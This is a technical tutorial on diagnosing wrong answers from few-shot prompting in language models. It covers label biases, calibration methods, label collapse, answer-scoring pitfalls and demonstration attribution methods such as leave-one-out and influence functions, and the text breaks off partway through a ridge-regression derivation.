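# Diagnosing errors in in-context learning by tracing how demonstrations reach the answer

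## How demonstrations produce an answer, and what a diagnosis has to explain

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, someone who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative can type out a few reviews with their labels, add a new review and let the model continue the text. Each worked example is called a demonstration. A prompt with demonstrations is "few-shot", and a prompt without any is "zero-shot". In-context learning often works well, but demonstrations can also cause errors, and the output is often a single word that doesn't show which demonstrations affected it.

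Take this prompt:

```
Review: A warm, funny film. Answer: positive
Review: The plot goes nowhere. Answer: negative
Review: Superb acting throughout. Answer: positive
Review: I wanted my money back. Answer: negative
Review: Slow to start, but I loved the ending. Answer:
```

The right answer is "positive". Suppose the model writes "negative".

The first four lines are the demonstrations. Each has an input (the text of the review) and a label word ("positive" or "negative"). "Review:" and "Answer:" are template tokens, the wording that recurs in every line. The fifth review is the test item. The last token of the prompt, the colon after the final "Answer", is the answer position, where the model makes its prediction.

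### From tokens to a prediction

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, an internal state that the model updates through a stack of layers. GPT2-XL, an older model common in this research, has 48 layers. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward layer to this state instead of overwriting it.

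A feed-forward layer processes each position on its own, while attention heads use the states at the current position and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Any effect a demonstration has on the answer must therefore pass through attention at some point, so cutting the right attention links should remove it. Because attention heads don't use later positions, the internal states over the four demonstrations are the same whichever review comes fifth. The fifth review can still change what the answer position takes from those states.

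An attention head works with three vectors, each the product of an internal state and a learned matrix. The position that receives information supplies a query vector. Every position that the head can read supplies a key vector and a value vector. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), slightly simplified, the weight that position t gives to position i is

```
weight(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d)
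```

where q is the query, k the key, d the length of these vectors, and j runs over all positions up to t. This is a softmax: it turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the state at position t. So queries and keys settle where a head reads from, values settle what it carries, and an error can start in either.

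After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the answer position by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called its logit. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For the film prompt, only the logits of "positive" and "negative" matter much, and the useful quantity is the first minus the second, which we call the separation. A separation of 0.4 gives "positive" about 60% of the probability that the two words share, and a separation of −0.4 gives it about 40%. The separation is worth checking before looking for causes, because a wrong answer at −0.1 is close to a tie and almost any edit to the prompt could overturn it, whereas one at −5 must have a sizeable cause.

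Most accounts of in-context learning include induction heads, attention heads that match the current token to an earlier occurrence and copy what came next, so that after the sequence A, B, … A they favour B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined the heads by this behaviour and argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally. In the film prompt, the last "Answer:" matches four earlier ones, each followed by a label word, so an induction head would raise "positive" and "negative" together. That would help explain why the model replies with one of these two words, but not which one it chooses, since each label appears twice. Later evidence also suggests that induction heads are less central than they once seemed. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) switched off heads in 12 models and compared induction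 heads with "function-vector" heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole. In models above a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads badly hurt few-shot accuracy, while removing induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads, provided the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also reports that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads in three more models, though two of them depended on induction heads more than the third did.

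### Three sources of a wrong answer

The model could have written "negative" because it cannot do the task with any prompt, because it can do the task but these demonstrations failed to help, or because the demonstrations caused an error it would not have made without them. Each case calls for a different remedy (another model, better examples, or fewer examples, respectively), so it helps to find out which applies before examining the model's internals. Three kinds of run are usually enough: one without demonstrations, one with the given demonstrations, and one or more with altered demonstrations. The altered demonstrations can be new correct examples, the same examples with different labels, or random text of the same length.

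| No demonstrations | Given demonstrations | Altered demonstrations | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right with random text of equal length | what the demonstrations contain caused the error |
| right | wrong | wrong even with random text of equal length | the longer prompt may be enough to cause the error |
| wrong | wrong | right with other correct examples | the given demonstrations failed to help |
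| wrong | wrong | wrong with everything tried | the model probably cannot do the task |

The last row can't be more certain than "probably", because another prompt might still succeed. The zero-shot column can also mislead, because a model can fail there just from not knowing the answer format. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on sorting Ukrainian news into seven categories. Mistral 7B got 6.9% right without demonstrations and 54.4% with them. Guessing would give about 14%, so the model more likely failed to name the categories in the expected form than failed to understand the news. Anyone running the comparison should count malformed answers separately from wrong ones.

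Demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy even when they are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled film reviews. They then reversed the sentiment of some reviews, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% with ordinary reviews to 56.9% when all 32 were edited, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Accuracy dropped only mildly in a control that replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", so the damage came from the content of the edited reviews, not from disruption of the prompt. Accuracy barely changed for the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, which suggests that this weakness shrinks with scale.

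Newer models still have a version of this problem. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked reasoning demonstrations lowered the accuracy of every reasoning model tested on two hard benchmarks, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, and that adding more demonstrations lowered it further. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports a milder effect on mathematics, where even improved demonstrations helped strong models little or not at all compared with a zero-shot prompt.

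The random-text run is worth including because few-shot prompts are longer than zero-shot ones, by five to eight times in Ovcharov's tests. He measured how far the internal state at the answer position moved when he added demonstrations, and how far it moved when he added random tokens of the same length instead. The random tokens alone produced 79% of the movement in Llama 3.3 70B and 14% in Granite 8B. The control is rough, because random text differs from real reviews in more than its meaning, but without it one can easily mistake an effect of length for an effect of a demonstration.

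Ovcharov writes that demonstrations actively harm Llama 3.3 70B. The model's accuracy on the news task fell from 58.3% without demonstrations to 55.9% with them, and rose to 59.3% when he blocked attention from the last token to the demonstrations. These percentages correspond to 119, 114 and 121 correct answers out of 204. The experimental design is worth imitating, but the result does not establish much, because the drop was not statistically significant and he tested only one compressed version of the model.

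### Why accuracy does not show how the model used the prompt

The runs above compare right and wrong answers, but they cannot show what a right answer is based on, because the different things a model might rely on usually lead to the same answer. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, made them lead to different answers. Their models sorted political texts using a codebook, a written list of category definitions. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, adding 20 similar labelled examples to the codebook raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.548 to 0.774 (weighted F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1). Giving each report the most common label among the same 20 examples, without using a language model, recovered 93% of that gain, so the higher score does not show that the examples helped the model apply the definitions.

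That alone proves only that the neighbours' labels were enough to produce the improvement, not that the model used them. So Mishra and colleagues also reassigned labels among the demonstrations, leaving the texts, their order and the definitions unchanged. The score against the original labels fell to 0.455. The model was largely following the demonstrations, which accuracy on the ordinary prompt could not have shown. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *From Copying to Composition* that a model that reuses the output of a similar demonstration will, in most tests, give the same answer as one that combines rules from across the prompt.

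### Do the labels in the demonstrations matter?

For a while, the best-known view was that it hardly matters whether the demonstrations are labelled correctly. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts with no demonstrations, correctly labelled ones and randomly labelled ones on 26 datasets, using 16 demonstrations by default. Random labels lowered most models' performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes had larger effects. When the model had to predict the label directly, replacing the label words with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. In most set-ups, replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey which labels exist, what sort of text to expect and what format to use. If that were a complete account,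 a mislabelled demonstration would seldom cause a wrong answer.

It was not the whole story. Random labels are a weak treatment to begin with, since in a two-label task half of them are still correct. The averages also hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) went back over 17 classification datasets one by one. Accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on average for each percentage point of labels made wrong, and by about 0.8 on a hate-speech dataset, where all-correct and all-wrong labels put the model GPT-J as much as 80 points apart. Tasks that showed little effect tended to be tasks the models could barely do in the first place. The same work offers a ratio that puts the three runs into one number:

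```
label effect = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no demonstrations)
```

Suppose accuracy is 60% without demonstrations, 80% with correctly labeled ones and 70% with randomly labeled ones. Randomizing the labels removes 10 of the 20 points that demonstrations add, so the ratio is 0.5, and half of the benefit depends on correct labels. The ratio means little when correctly labeled demonstrations do not improve accuracy, because the denominator is then zero or negative.

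Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured how random labels affect the probability of the right answer, which can fall without changing accuracy. If random labels lower that probability from 0.95 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same, but the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability, drops from −0.05 to −0.51. By this measure, LLaMA-2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, and smaller models usually did too wherever they beat guessing. Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: they did not look at probabilities, they stopped at 16 demonstrations although the effect grows with more, they tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and some of their tasks may have been near guessing level. Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model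 could have seen in training, which was to tell apart private messages written by two of the paper's authors. LLaMA-2 models did better than chance on it, which they could only do by learning from the prompt which messages went with which name.

The older finding still holds in a narrower form. Demonstrations help a model recognise the task and its labels, and they also help it choose the right label for each input. Wrong labels interfere only with the second effect. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two effects to separate sets of attention heads. Removing one set stops the model from recognising the task and its labels, while removing the other mainly makes it choose the wrong label. How much each effect contributes varies by model. In models that take audio, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the labels left the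 format of the answers intact and concluded that the demonstrations mostly supply the labels and the format.

Flipping the labels is a harsher test than randomising them. Flipping exchanges the labels consistently, so that every good review carries "negative", and the demonstrations teach a coherent rule that contradicts what the label words mean. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, did this with eight demonstrations on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% without demonstrations, 92.5% with correct ones and 47.4% with flipped ones. The labels matter, but the model did not adopt the reversed rule, since its answers matched the flipped labels only 52.6% of the time, about chance. Krishna Kumar puts more weight on another figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. He defines it as the share of answers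 that match both the true label and the flipped one, which would be zero for any model because the two labels always differ.

### What a complete diagnosis contains

If the labels, the texts and the length of the prompt can all affect the answer, then "the demonstrations caused it" is only the beginning of an explanation. A complete diagnosis of the wrong "negative" identifies the tokens responsible, perhaps the label word in the fourth demonstration, and the attention links, with their layers, that carried information from those tokens to the answer position. It also includes an intervention that changes the answer as these findings predict.

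In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that label words gather information from the preceding text in the early layers, and that the answer position later draws that information from them. If so, cutting the label words off from the preceding text should change the output when done in early layers but not in late ones. They tested this prediction in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Cutting those links in the first five layers changed the output markedly, while cutting them in the last five made almost no difference. Cutting off random other words also had almost no effect.

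Without the intervention, we can only guess which tokens and which route were involved, even when the attention weights look convincing. Ovcharov computed the share of the last token's attention that went to the demonstrations in each of his models, and found no correlation between that share and whether the demonstrations helped (0.02). The model with the highest share, Mistral Nemo 12B at 72%, gained 26 points from the demonstrations.

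The intervention also has to be specific. Blocking the label word in the fourth demonstration might change the answer to "positive" only because the block gives the model a label bias, a tendency to give one label regardless of the test item. The model would then label the fifth review correctly and the diagnosis would seem correct, but trying the same block on a bad review would reveal the bias.

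## Checking whether the answer depends on the test item

When the model wrongly answers "negative" to the fifth review in the film prompt, the first step is to check whether it would answer "negative" to any review. This requires no access to the model's internals. One can keep the four demonstrations and the template fixed, substitute twenty other reviews one at a time, ten positive and ten negative, and count the answers. If the model answers "negative" to all twenty, the fifth review had little to do with the error, and there is no point in asking which of its words misled the model. If it answers "negative" to about half, mostly the negative ones, the error is specific to the fifth review.

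Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model's answer depends on the test item. On ten good and ten bad reviews, a model that always writes "negative" scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average. More generally, if a model answers "positive" for a share p of a test set with equal classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 0.5 + min(p, 1 − p). At p = 0.9, that ceiling is 60%. When the classes are unequal, a model can score well without using the review at all. If 80 of 100 reviews are good, a model that always writes "positive" scores 80%.

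### Reading the separation across test items

Counting answers shows which label word won, but not by how much. The separation, described earlier in words, shows both:

```
sep(x) = logit(positive | x) − logit(negative | x)
       = log [ P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) ]
```

Here x is the test item together with its demonstrations. The two lines are equal because the softmax divides both words' scores by the same total, which cancels. This requires only one run of the model per test item, without generating any text.

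In an invented example, four reviews have separations of 3.1, 2.6, 1.4 and 0.9. All are above zero, so the model answers "positive" four times. Subtracting their mean of 2.0 leaves 1.1, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.1, which gives two of each label. If the first two reviews are good and the last two bad, all four answers are now right. The model's separations were already higher for the good reviews than for the bad ones, but an offset of 2.0 shared by every review kept them all above zero.

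Now suppose that the good reviews are the ones at 3.1 and 0.9. Subtracting the mean still gives two of each label, but only two of the four answers are right. The separation varies from review to review, but not according to whether the review is good. Subtracting 2.8 instead gives three right answers, but no offset gets all four right. It helps to look at separations over many test items, because a single value of −5 could come from a very bad review or from a prompt that gives about −5 for every review.

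### Kinds of label bias

A prompt can produce such an offset in several ways. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified three biases in GPT-3, including majority label bias and recency bias. Majority label bias is a tendency to give the most common label among the demonstrations. To detect it, they put four film reviews in the prompt, varied how many were positive, and counted how often a 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "Positive" on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat labels near the end of the prompt, which they detected by changing the order of the demonstrations. When three positive demonstrations came before one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative". For some sets of four demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order alone.

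The third bias, common-token bias, is a tendency to predict words that were frequent in the training data. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 label names, how often the model predicted a name correlated with the name's frequency on the web (a correlation of 0.67). The prompts contained no demonstrations, so demonstrations could not have caused the imbalance.

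Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sorted the biases by which part of the prompt produces them. Vanilla-label bias, which includes common-token bias, comes from the label words themselves. Context-label bias comes from the template and the demonstrations, so it includes majority and recency bias. They also described a new kind, domain-label bias, which comes from the vocabulary of the texts the model has to classify.

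The test for domain-label bias replaces the test item with random words. On a set of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral", random English words gave GPT-J no preference for either label. With random words drawn from the tweets themselves, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The random words formed no sentences, so the model was responding to vocabulary and not to what anyone had written. Fei and colleagues measure the bias as

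```
bias = ½ Σ_y | P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the task) |
```

where the sum runs over the labels y. If the English words give exactly 0.5 for each label, the bias on the tweets is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. On datasets where this number was large, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, whichever demonstrations the prompt contained. Going from 8 to 16 demonstrations did not solve the problem either. In such a case, someone looking for the one bad demonstration may not find it, because the main cause is elsewhere.

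Label length can also bias the answer. A model's probability for a label of several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each below one, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, call this label length bias and show that the usual remedy, averaging over the label's tokens, creates a new problem. If "sport" has a probability of 0.4, and "business news" has 0.3 for its first token and 0.9 for its second, the product for "business news" is 0.27, so the model predicts "sport". The geometric mean of 0.3 and 0.9 is 0.52, so after averaging the model predicts "business news" instead, because "news" is easy to predict after "business". On a set of Yahoo questions, Llama 3.1 8B predicted "Health" and "Sports" far too often before averaging, and "Business & Finance" too often after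 it.

One can detect label length bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label with how often that label is correct, and checking whether the difference varies with label length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense correct the bias by dividing each label's averaged probability by the averaged probability it gets when the test item is an empty string or a placeholder. On eight datasets, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, from 54.7 to 63.5. It lowered the score on two datasets with only four or five classes, where the demonstrations already showed every label.

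### Label collapse when the demonstrations are balanced

Balancing the demonstrations removes majority bias, but Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, found that it often leaves much of the trouble in place. They define label collapse as giving the same label whatever the test item.

They tested five models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base write text one token at a time, left to right. The other three are diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several rounds. LLaDA-8B-Instruct is a chat-tuned version of LLaDA-8B-Base, while iLLaDA-8B-Base was trained separately from scratch, so the three form two lineages.

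The label words came in 20 pairs, such as positive/negative, safe/unsafe and circle/square, and the inputs were film reviews or statements to sort by safety. For ten of the pairs, Guo and Yuan kept the same film reviews and exchanged only the label words, so that a good review might carry "fast" and a bad one "slow". They put the same demonstrations in four orders: alternating (PNPN, where P is the first label word and N the second), grouped (all P, then all N), in blocks of three (PPPNNN), and shuffled. The number of demonstrations ran from 4 to 30 in the main comparisons, though not every model saw every combination. Each condition used 200 test items with equal classes. Guo and Yuan graded the results as follows:

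| Grade | Share of answers giving the first label word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard collapse | at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, in every condition for that model and pair | at most 0.55 |
| Collapse | at most 0.20 or at least 0.80 | at most 0.60 |
| Drift | at least 0.15 away from 0.5 | at least 0.70 |
| Healthy | less than 0.15 away from 0.5 | at least 0.85 |

The grades don't cover every case. For example, a model that gives each of the two words half the time and is right half the time gets no grade, although its answers are just as useless.

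With eight demonstrations in alternating order, these were the shares of answers that gave the first word of the pair:

| Label words | LLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | iLLaDA | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle/square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| safe/unsafe | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| positive/negative | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| easy/hard | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
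| fast/slow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| strong/weak | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

The circle/square labels failed everywhere. In 170 of 172 conditions with at least four demonstrations, more than 80% of the answers were "circle". All five models favored "circle" without demonstrations, giving it an average of 70% to 83% of the two words' combined probability. Neither word has an obvious connection to the inputs, so the models could learn which word stood for which class only from the demonstrations. If they failed to learn this, their initial preference for "circle" would decide every answer.

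The models differed on safe/unsafe. Without demonstrations, iLLaDA leaned slightly towards "safe" (0.61), but the demonstrations reversed this bias, and it answered "unsafe" to every test item in all 51 conditions with at least four demonstrations. Qwen3.5 answered "safe" at most 3% of the time in all 24 of its conditions. Llama-3 moved gradually back towards balance as Guo and Yuan added demonstrations. LLaDA's answers depended on the order of the demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, its share of "safe" answers was 0.35 when the demonstrations alternated and 0.02 when they were grouped.

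The two diffusion lineages mostly failed on different pairs. With 12 demonstrations in blocks of three, LLaDA collapsed on six of the ten pairs that reused the film reviews (fast/slow, kind/cruel, light/dark, quiet/loud, rich/poor and wet/dry), and iLLaDA collapsed on none. On safe/unsafe, iLLaDA collapsed while LLaDA kept some ability. Guo and Yuan call the two sets of failing pairs nearly disjoint, but the overlap includes circle/square and, with eight alternating demonstrations, easy/hard. The lineages differ both in the amount of training data (2.3 trillion tokens for LLaDA, 12 trillion for iLLaDA) and in how their developers trained them, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. Whatever the cause, the label words that fail in one model are a poor guide to which will fail in another.

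Reordering the demonstrations never fixed the worst cases, but it could reverse milder ones. With ancient/modern, all five models collapsed to "modern" when the demonstrations were grouped by label. When the labels alternated, LLaDA, LLaDA-Instruct and Llama-3 answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. Recency bias would explain the grouped result, since that prompt ends with a run of "modern" demonstrations, but not the alternating result, since that prompt also ends on "modern".

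The model's bias between the label words before it sees any demonstrations better predicts which label it collapses to. The direction of this bias matched the collapse in 33 of the 45 combinations of model and label pair that collapsed. Word frequency did not predict the direction, because in the 14 cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model favored the more common word in seven. This is evidence against treating every label-word preference as common-token bias, as Zhao and colleagues define it. Label length does not explain the collapses either, because new/old collapsed in four of the five models even though both words are single tokens in all five.

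The positive/negative row warrants some caution. Llama-3 scored between 48% and 52% on ordinary film reviews with alternating demonstrations, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on the same dataset in Krishna Kumar's experiment with eight correct demonstrations. The two experiments used different model versions and prompts. Guo and Yuan report that an earlier template, with a space after the final "Answer:", changed the direction of the bias. Their results show that collapse can happen with balanced demonstrations, but are weaker evidence of how often it happens with a well-tested prompt.

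Collapse also occurs with more than two labels. Guo and Yuan also had seven models sort news into four topics, using sets of label words such as north/south/east/west. In 219 of the 480 conditions with label words unrelated to the topics and at least 12 demonstrations, the model gave the same word for 70% or more of the test items. If the four classes are equally common, a fully collapsed model scores 25% on this task.

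### Calibration as a test of where the bias comes from

Researchers developed calibration methods to correct label bias, but they also help diagnose it. For two labels, each method amounts to answering "positive" when sep(x) is above a reference value c instead of zero. The methods obtain c in different ways, so the ones that restore balance give a clue to the source of the bias.

Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration, which keeps the demonstrations but replaces the test item with something meant to be empty, such as "N/A". With one positive and one negative film review in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the test item was "N/A". This makes c = log(0.618 / 0.382), or about 0.48, so subtracting c would change a review with a separation of 0.3 from "positive" to "negative". If this correction restores balance, the label words, template and demonstrations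 can produce the bias without a real test item.

But "N/A" isn't always neutral. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) examined a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards predicting that the sentence answers the question. Contextual calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%. Fei and colleagues found that "N/A" also skewed GPT-J's calibration on sentiment tasks. Their alternative, domain-context calibration, averages over 20 strings of random words from the task's own texts, so that c also includes domain-label bias.

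PMI scoring (for pointwise mutual information) began as a solution to a different problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that a model spreads its probability over every valid wording of an answer, including wordings that are not among the options. If the options include "whirlpool bath" but not "bathtub", much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", and a wrong option can win. They therefore divided each option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short, generic piece of text:

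```
PMI score = log [ P(answer | full question) / P(answer | generic text) ]
```

For "The bar closed because", the generic text is just "because". Guo and Yuan instead used the same test item without demonstrations as the reference. If subtracting this reference restores balance, the bias was present before the demonstrations were added. But the subtraction also removes the information the model gets from the test item alone, so this version can fail for reasons unrelated to bias.

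Zhou and colleagues' batch calibration sets c to the mean over a batch of real test items, as in the invented example with a mean of 2.0. It raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy on 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% with one demonstration per class.

Guo and Yuan applied the three methods to 45 collapsed conditions with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration rebalanced 16, their version of PMI scoring rebalanced 4, and batch calibration rebalanced all 45. They take the last figure as a sign that one shared offset caused each collapse, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting the mean from almost any set of varying numbers, even noise, leaves some above zero and some below. Accuracy is more informative. Batch calibration restored it in 36 of the 45 conditions, reaching at least 89% in 25 of those 36. In those 36, the separations did depend on the test item in the right way,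 but a shared offset had hidden this.

In the other nine, the labels came out balanced but the answers were still poor. After centring, the separations did not follow the true class, much as in the invented case where the good reviews had 3.1 and 0.9. Changing the threshold seldom repairs such a prompt, and every calibration method that Guo and Yuan tried failed on eight of the nine. Other label words or demonstrations might work, or the model may be unable to do the task in this form. The model may still have had some information about the test item, since an earlier layer could hold information that never reaches the label logits.

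A blank test item often reproduces only part of the offset, which helps explain the gap between 16 and 45. If real reviews have a mean separation of 6 and "N/A" gives 3, subtracting 3 still leaves most reviews "positive". Among the most severe collapses, contextual calibration failed in all 18 conditions where the blank item accounted for less than 55% of the offset. Random words from the task did no better overall, rebalancing 16 of the 45. So the missing part does not seem to come from vocabulary alone, and may depend on how the model processes complete sentences after the demonstrations. Guo and Yuan do not identify the cause.

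Batch calibration requires more than one test item and knowledge, or an assumption, of how common each class is among them. If all four invented reviews are good, the original answers were all correct, and subtracting the mean makes two of them wrong. The check at the start of this section therefore uses ten good and ten bad reviews. Zhou and colleagues got strong results with only about ten unlabelled test items, but their method lowered accuracy on some tasks. For example, PaLM 2-L's accuracy at recognising duplicate questions fell from 82.6% to 79.6%, and uneven classes are one possible cause. Anyone with the true labels can compare the separations of the good reviews directly with those of the bad ones, without assuming how common each class is.

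### Errors in reading the answer

A fault in the scoring script can look like label collapse. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split some label words into pieces. All three diffusion models tokenize "ancient" as "an" and "cient", so a script that checks only the first token misses the answer. In one condition, Guo and Yuan's original script recorded that LLaDA never answered "ancient", although it had done so for all 200 test items. Comparing first tokens also fails to distinguish labels such as "very positive" and "very negative", which both begin with "very". Capital letters and line breaks before the answer can cause scoring errors too. Reading the complete answer as text avoids most of these errors. Reading separations needs more care because, if either label has several tokens, one has to score the whole label, which reintroduces label length bias.

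Some answers fall outside the label set, and it is best to count these separately. With right/left as labels, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote "wrong" or "middle". LLaDA-Instruct wrote "neutral" in roughly 10% to 20% of its answers with three to eight demonstrations. On right/left, iLLaDA appeared to collapse to "left" because it rarely wrote "right", but with alternating demonstrations 37% to 80% of its answers were neither word. When it did use one of the two, it was correct at least 90% of the time.

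The separation cannot reveal this problem because it compares only two words. "Positive" can score far above "negative" while a third word scores higher than both. The separation can also disagree with the written answer in a diffusion model, which revises its output over several rounds. With true/false, LLaDA-Instruct's separations after a single pass gave the right label for 65% to 94% of test items, depending on the number of alternating demonstrations, yet 69% to 99% of the answers it wrote were "true". Such large disagreements were rare. In 88% of the 1,502 conditions where Guo and Yuan could compare the two readings, the share of first-word answers differed by less than 0.10. Still, generating at least some answers in full is worthwhile before relying on the logits alone.

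## Finding which demonstration caused the error

Suppose the film prompt shows no general label bias, but the model still writes "negative" for "Slow to start, but I loved the ending." The next step is to find which of the four demonstrations pushed it towards that answer. Scoring whole demonstrations before individual tokens is quicker, because four demonstrations need only a handful of runs.

### Removing one demonstration at a time

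The most direct method is leave-one-out. One removes a demonstration, runs the prompt again and measures the change in the log-probability of the right answer:

```
score(i) = log P(right answer | all demonstrations)
         − log P(right answer | all demonstrations except i)
```

A positive score means the demonstration helped, and a negative score means it hurt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) computes the same difference for the response the model gave. If that response is wrong, the signs mean the opposite, and the demonstrations that pushed the model into the error get positive scores.

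Here are some invented numbers for the film prompt, where the right answer is "positive":

| Demonstration removed | P(positive) | log P(positive) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | −0.92 | |
| 1. "A warm, funny film" (positive) | 0.35 | −1.05 | +0.13 |
| 2. "The plot goes nowhere" (negative) | 0.44 | −0.82 | −0.10 |
| 3. "Superb acting throughout" (positive) | 0.33 | −1.11 | +0.19 |
| 4. "I wanted my money back" (negative) | 0.62 | −0.48 | −0.44 |

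The fourth demonstration has the most negative score, and only its removal changes the answer. But removing it also leaves two positive demonstrations and one negative, with a positive one last. Majority bias and recency bias would both raise P(positive) after that change, regardless of the fourth review's content.

A better test is to replace the fourth demonstration with another negative review. If P(positive) is still about 0.60, something about "I wanted my money back" caused the error. If it falls to 0.42, most of the score came from balance and order. Repeating the removal with a clearly bad review as the test item helps distinguish a fix from a change in label bias.

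A demonstration's position also affects what its score measures. Removing the first demonstration changes the internal states over all the others, so its score includes those indirect effects. Removing the fourth leaves the states over the first three unchanged, because they come earlier in the prompt.

Leave-one-out can also miss the cause when two demonstrations are redundant. Suppose a longer prompt contains two nearly identical misleading reviews, A and B. P(positive) is 0.40 with both present, 0.41 with either one removed, and 0.75 with both removed. Each review gets a score of about −0.02, although removing the pair raises the log-probability by 0.63. Removing demonstrations in pairs would reveal this, but a prompt with 20 demonstrations has 190 pairs to test.

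*DemoShapley* (2024) instead averages a demonstration's effect over prompts of different sizes, starting from a prompt with no demonstrations. In the example, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, A lowers the log-probability by 0.60 when B is absent and by 0.02 when B is present. The average is 0.31, and B has the same average, so the two scores add up to the joint effect. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) adds one demonstration to a prompt that has none and measures how much easier the right answer becomes. This also avoids the redundancy problem, but in a classification task the prompt then shows only one label, which can itself bias the answer.

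Leave-one-out takes one run per demonstration plus one for the full prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to reduce this computation, including storing and reusing internal states, scoring groups of passages before single ones, and running a proxy model instead. A proxy is risky for diagnosis because it may not make the same error.

### Estimating influence from a single run

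Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without refitting the model. They work through the model's parameters, which in-context learning does not change. *DETAIL* (2024) solves this by treating in-context learning as a regression that the model carries out internally. It fits an actual regression to the model's internal states and applies influence functions to that regression.

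The method first runs the prompt once and records a middle-layer state at the last token before each label. In the film prompt, this is the colon after each "Answer". The state there can contain information about the review and everything before it, but not about the label, which comes later. If m_i is this state for demonstration i and y_i is its label as a number, the next step is to find the weights β that minimise

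```
Σ_i (m_i · β − y_i)² + λ ‖β‖²
```

This is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, many different β would fit the labels perfectly, because each state in a 7-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 numbers and the prompt may have only 20 demonstrations. The influence of demonstration i on the test item is then, up to a constant factor,

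```
influence(i, test) = g_test · H⁻¹ g_i

where  g = m (m · β − y) + λβ
       H = Σ_j m_j m_jᵀ + λI
```

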